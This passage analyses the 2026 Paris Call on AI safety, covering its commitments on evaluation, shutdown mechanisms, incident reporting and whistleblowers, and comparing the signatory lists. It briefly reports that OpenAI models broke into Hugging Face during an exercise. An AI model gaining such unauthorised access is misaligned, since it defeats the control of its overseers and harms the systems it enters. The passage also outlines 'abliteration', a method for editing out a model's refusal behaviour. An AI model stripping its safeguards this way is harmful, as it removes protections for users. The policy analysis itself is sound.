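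The two meetings may have overlapped. Downing Street published its readout of the call at 6:18 pm Paris time, so the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had joined by then, and the foreign ministers most likely discussed AI that afternoon. A government that attended one meeting did not necessarily attend the other. The United States took part in both, but through different cabinet members.

### Who promises what

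The complete English text is available as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Call is a political declaration, not a treaty, and it has no deadlines, budget or enforcement body, so its choice of verbs matters. In some clauses the signatories "commit" to an action, and in others they only "recognize" or "acknowledge" that something is important.

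| Subject | Who undertakes it | Operative words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" |
| Non-sensitive evaluation findings | All signatories | "agree to publish" |
| Compliance with national safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure" |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need" |
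| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers of frontier models | "commit to disclose" |
| Independent evaluation of models | Developers of frontier models | commit to "support", with conditions |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers of frontier models | "commit to implement" |
| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers of frontier models | "acknowledge the risk" |
| Internal monitoring and testing | Developers of frontier models | "recognize the importance" |
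| Better incident reporting | All signatories | "recognize the value" |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" |

### A common way of evaluating models

AI companies test their models differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The first of the Call's three main commitments is for governments, researchers and developers to agree on technical standards, tools and methods, and to update them as models improve. They would focus on two kinds of risk. The first is dangerous misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second comes from the models themselves, as they become more autonomous or turn out to be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The Call names loss of control here, which the G7 ministers' declaration probably does not.

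The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository "could" include stress-test results, benchmarks and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would be dangerous. But the Call does not define "non-sensitive" or specify who decides, so a company could withhold merely embarrassing results by calling them sensitive.

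The signatories recognised the role of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States and South Korea among its first members. Both could therefore help develop the common methods through the network without signing the Call.

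### Responsibility and shutdown

The second main commitment contains the strongest wording in the Call. All the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. The standards are those the competent national authorities have established or recognised, so if a country's authorities have none, its companies have nothing to comply with. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are American companies, and the United States is not on the published lists of signatories.

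The developers' promise on independent evaluation is weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives a few outside testers limited access before a release could change nothing and still keep this promise. The promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks has no such conditions, but developers are unlikely to know about risks that nobody has looked for.

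In the most concrete undertaking, developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or stop a model, including during training and internal use. This matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were working on an exercise, not serving customers. Stopping a model also depends on noticing in time that something is wrong, but developers only "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring. They also commit only to "working on" a clear governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight.

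In the Call, governments recognised that legal frameworks need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but they did not commit to changing the law. The stated aims are to protect the people affected and to give companies legal certainty. These aims can conflict. A law could clarify responsibility by making developers pay for all the harm their models cause, or by capping their payments at a trivial sum.

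### Open-weight models

The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, so it does not apply to open-weight models that other people have downloaded or to stolen copies. In a separate clause on open-weight models, developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove or circumvent safeguards. The clause mentions "abliteration", a technique for finding the pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse harmful requests and then editing the model to suppress it. Users can do this without the developer's cooperation.

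Developers also acknowledged the importance of addressing this risk "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development" for research, innovation and safety. They did not promise to test whether safeguards survive tampering, or to keep the weights of especially dangerous models private. The mild wording is unsurprising because the signatories include Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which release open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. Macron might have lost their signatures with a stricter clause. The Call's main remedy for loss of control does not work on open-weight models, and its clause about them contains no remedy.

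### Incidents and whistleblowers

The third main commitment is to information sharing, reporting and early warning. Its details are much more tentative than its firm heading. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and want them to build on existing arrangements, such as those for cybersecurity incidents. They also recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other.

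The signatories recognised the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they did not promise to report any particular incident or agree to set up a body to receive reports. A company can therefore sign the Call and still keep an incident from governments, a problem Barrot had raised in October.

Governments went further than the companies on whistleblowers. They committed to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others with reasonable grounds can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Keeping this promise may require new laws in some countries, because a confidential channel does not by itself stop an employer from dismissing someone. The companies recognised the importance of internal reporting lines that protect their researchers, but did not promise not to retaliate.

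Macron's account of the meeting is more definite than the text of the Call. He wrote on X that "all" the participants had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and responsibility for developers. The United States took part but did not sign the Call. The signatories agreed to improve the sharing of alerts but did not agree on a procedure.

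### The earlier efforts that the Call cites

The Call presents itself as a continuation of five earlier efforts, the first of which is the Hiroshima process. That process has supporters well beyond the G7. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists Egypt and South Korea among the governments in the Friends Group, so two of the guests at the foreign ministers' meeting already supported the process.

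The second is the set of Frontier Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024. TVC News reports that the companies behind them included Google, Meta and firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Seoul commitments therefore covered several large developers that are missing from the Paris Call. They were also more specific on one point, because they relied on set risk thresholds. The Call's shutdown clause ensures that developers are able to stop, but the Call does not require them to define in advance when they would.

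The next two are the leaders' AI meeting at Évian in June 2026, where Altman said countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails (Newsday, 2026), and the Security Council meeting of 23 September that year.

The last is the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Paris Call gives only this title, without an author, date or summary. The title suggests a concern with keeping models under human control, but the Paris Call does not show who issued or signed the earlier appeal or what it demanded. Readers therefore cannot tell from the citation how much of it the Paris signatories were endorsing.

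In the Call, France left out its own AI Action Summit of February 2025, where dozens of countries signed a statement. The Call also does not mention the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI, which Egypt's foreign minister praised the same day, or the EU's AI Act, which already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

### Two lists of signatories

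Governments published different lists of who signed. On the evening of 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada named six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next morning, the Dutch government published a page that also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and gave 9 November as the date all nine signed. The Canadian list includes two G7 countries and the Dutch list includes four.

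The simplest explanation is that three more governments endorsed the text overnight. The Canadian page describes the statement as open to new endorsements and "being updated". But the nine countries on the Dutch list are France and the eight countries whose leaders joined Macron, so a Dutch official may have mistaken a list of participants for a list of signatories. Stanciuc still counted six signatories on the evening of 10 November. The Downing Street readout does not mention the Call or a signature. It says that Burnham thanked Macron, spoke about treatments for cancer and dementia as well as risks, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and promised to advance work on international AI standards.

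The Dutch list is good evidence because it comes from the foreign ministry of a country that signed. But it is the only evidence for Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and a statement from any of the three would be better.

The lists of companies differ too. Both include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, but only the Canadian page includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Canadian page also names four civil society signatories that the Dutch page omits: Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, the French group SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri). Since the Dutch page lists more countries but fewer companies, it is not simply a later version of the Canadian one.

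The wording varies slightly between versions. In the Dutch text and the Élysée's English version, the signatories describe an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version lacks "verification", which usually means checking whether others are keeping their promises. Canada published its text about an hour before the Élysée and may have used an earlier draft. The Élysée's French title, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), has the single word *sécurité* where the English title has both "safety" and "security".

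Other countries joined later. On 30 November Macron said that about 20 countries and the largest AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI, had joined France since the launch three weeks earlier, according to a Chinese news flash from Sina Finance (2026). All three companies were on the lists from the start, so 20 was probably the total number of countries, not the number added since the launch. Even so, the number of countries would have roughly doubled. The news flash does not name the countries, which could include any of the absent G7 members or guests.

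### The countries and companies that did not sign

Germany, Italy and the United States are on neither list, nor are the five countries France invited to the foreign ministers' meeting (Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Ukraine). None of these eight governments is known to have given a reason.

The American case differs from the others because Bessent attended, so Washington had an opportunity to sign. Stanciuc reports that it did not, which is unsurprising given the Trump administration's general views. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *'Rise to this moment'* that Trump rejects global AI rules of the kind Burnham wanted from the G20. However, that article described American policy before the Call existed, so it does not explain the November decision.

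For the other seven, absence is weaker evidence. Their leaders are not among the participants dpa lists, and it is unknown whether Macron invited them. Germany and Italy may have objected to a clause, wanted more time to consult or not taken part in the discussions. EU membership does not explain their absence, because Finland, France and the Netherlands are also members and signed. Black Forest Labs, a German company, and Domyn, an Italian one, also signed.

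The lists are short compared with the one from France's AI summit of February 2025. Germany, Italy, Brazil, South Korea, Ukraine, China and India all signed that summit's statement, according to the list that the Prime Minister of Canada published. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. DW reported that a spokesman for Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, said by contrast that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

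If the Dutch list is right, Britain signed the 2026 text after refusing to sign the 2025 one. The new text does more to meet Britain's earlier objection because it covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and gives governments and developers separate tasks. Britain also had a different prime minister, who wanted international standards to be a theme of his G20 presidency. The more specific text began with far fewer signatures, perhaps partly because Macron invited only a handful of leaders to the meeting.

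Google, which develops some of the most capable models in the world, is the most important company that did not sign. It had made the Seoul commitments, so it was not opposed to voluntary promises in general. Meta did not sign either, and no Chinese developer is on the lists. Several companies that did sign have little to do with frontier models, such as Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters. The developers' promises on disclosure and shutdown matter most for Anthropic and OpenAI, and competitors that have not signed are free to follow looser rules.

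### Criticism of the text

The French AI safety organisation CeSIA said that the Call lacks teeth, Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting. She also pointed out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. A shared limit would be a level of danger at which every developer must stop, for instance when a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Without one, two companies could obtain the same worrying result from the same test, and one could release its model while the other withheld its own, without either breaking the Call.

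According to TVC News, governments and companies agreed in Seoul in 2024 that the Paris summit of February 2025 would define such red lines. The summit did not do so, and the signatories of the Paris Call left them undefined again in November 2026.

No reply to CeSIA from the Élysée or the companies is on record. A defender of the Call could argue that limits have to wait for common tests, which are the first thing it promises, because a threshold means little if each company measures the danger differently. LawZero and SaferAI, which work to reduce the dangers of AI, signed the text. But the argument holds only if the tests arrive soon, and the Call sets no date for them and does not specify who will write them.

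Macron later described the Call in stronger terms. On 30 November, while promoting France 2030, his government's investment plan for AI and other industries, he presented it as a shared commitment to safety "rules" based on independent evaluation, common standards and clear responsibilities. He added that a country must first be strong if it wants to write the rules. The Call contains promises to work towards such evaluation, standards and responsibilities, but the only binding rules are those that national authorities choose to adopt.
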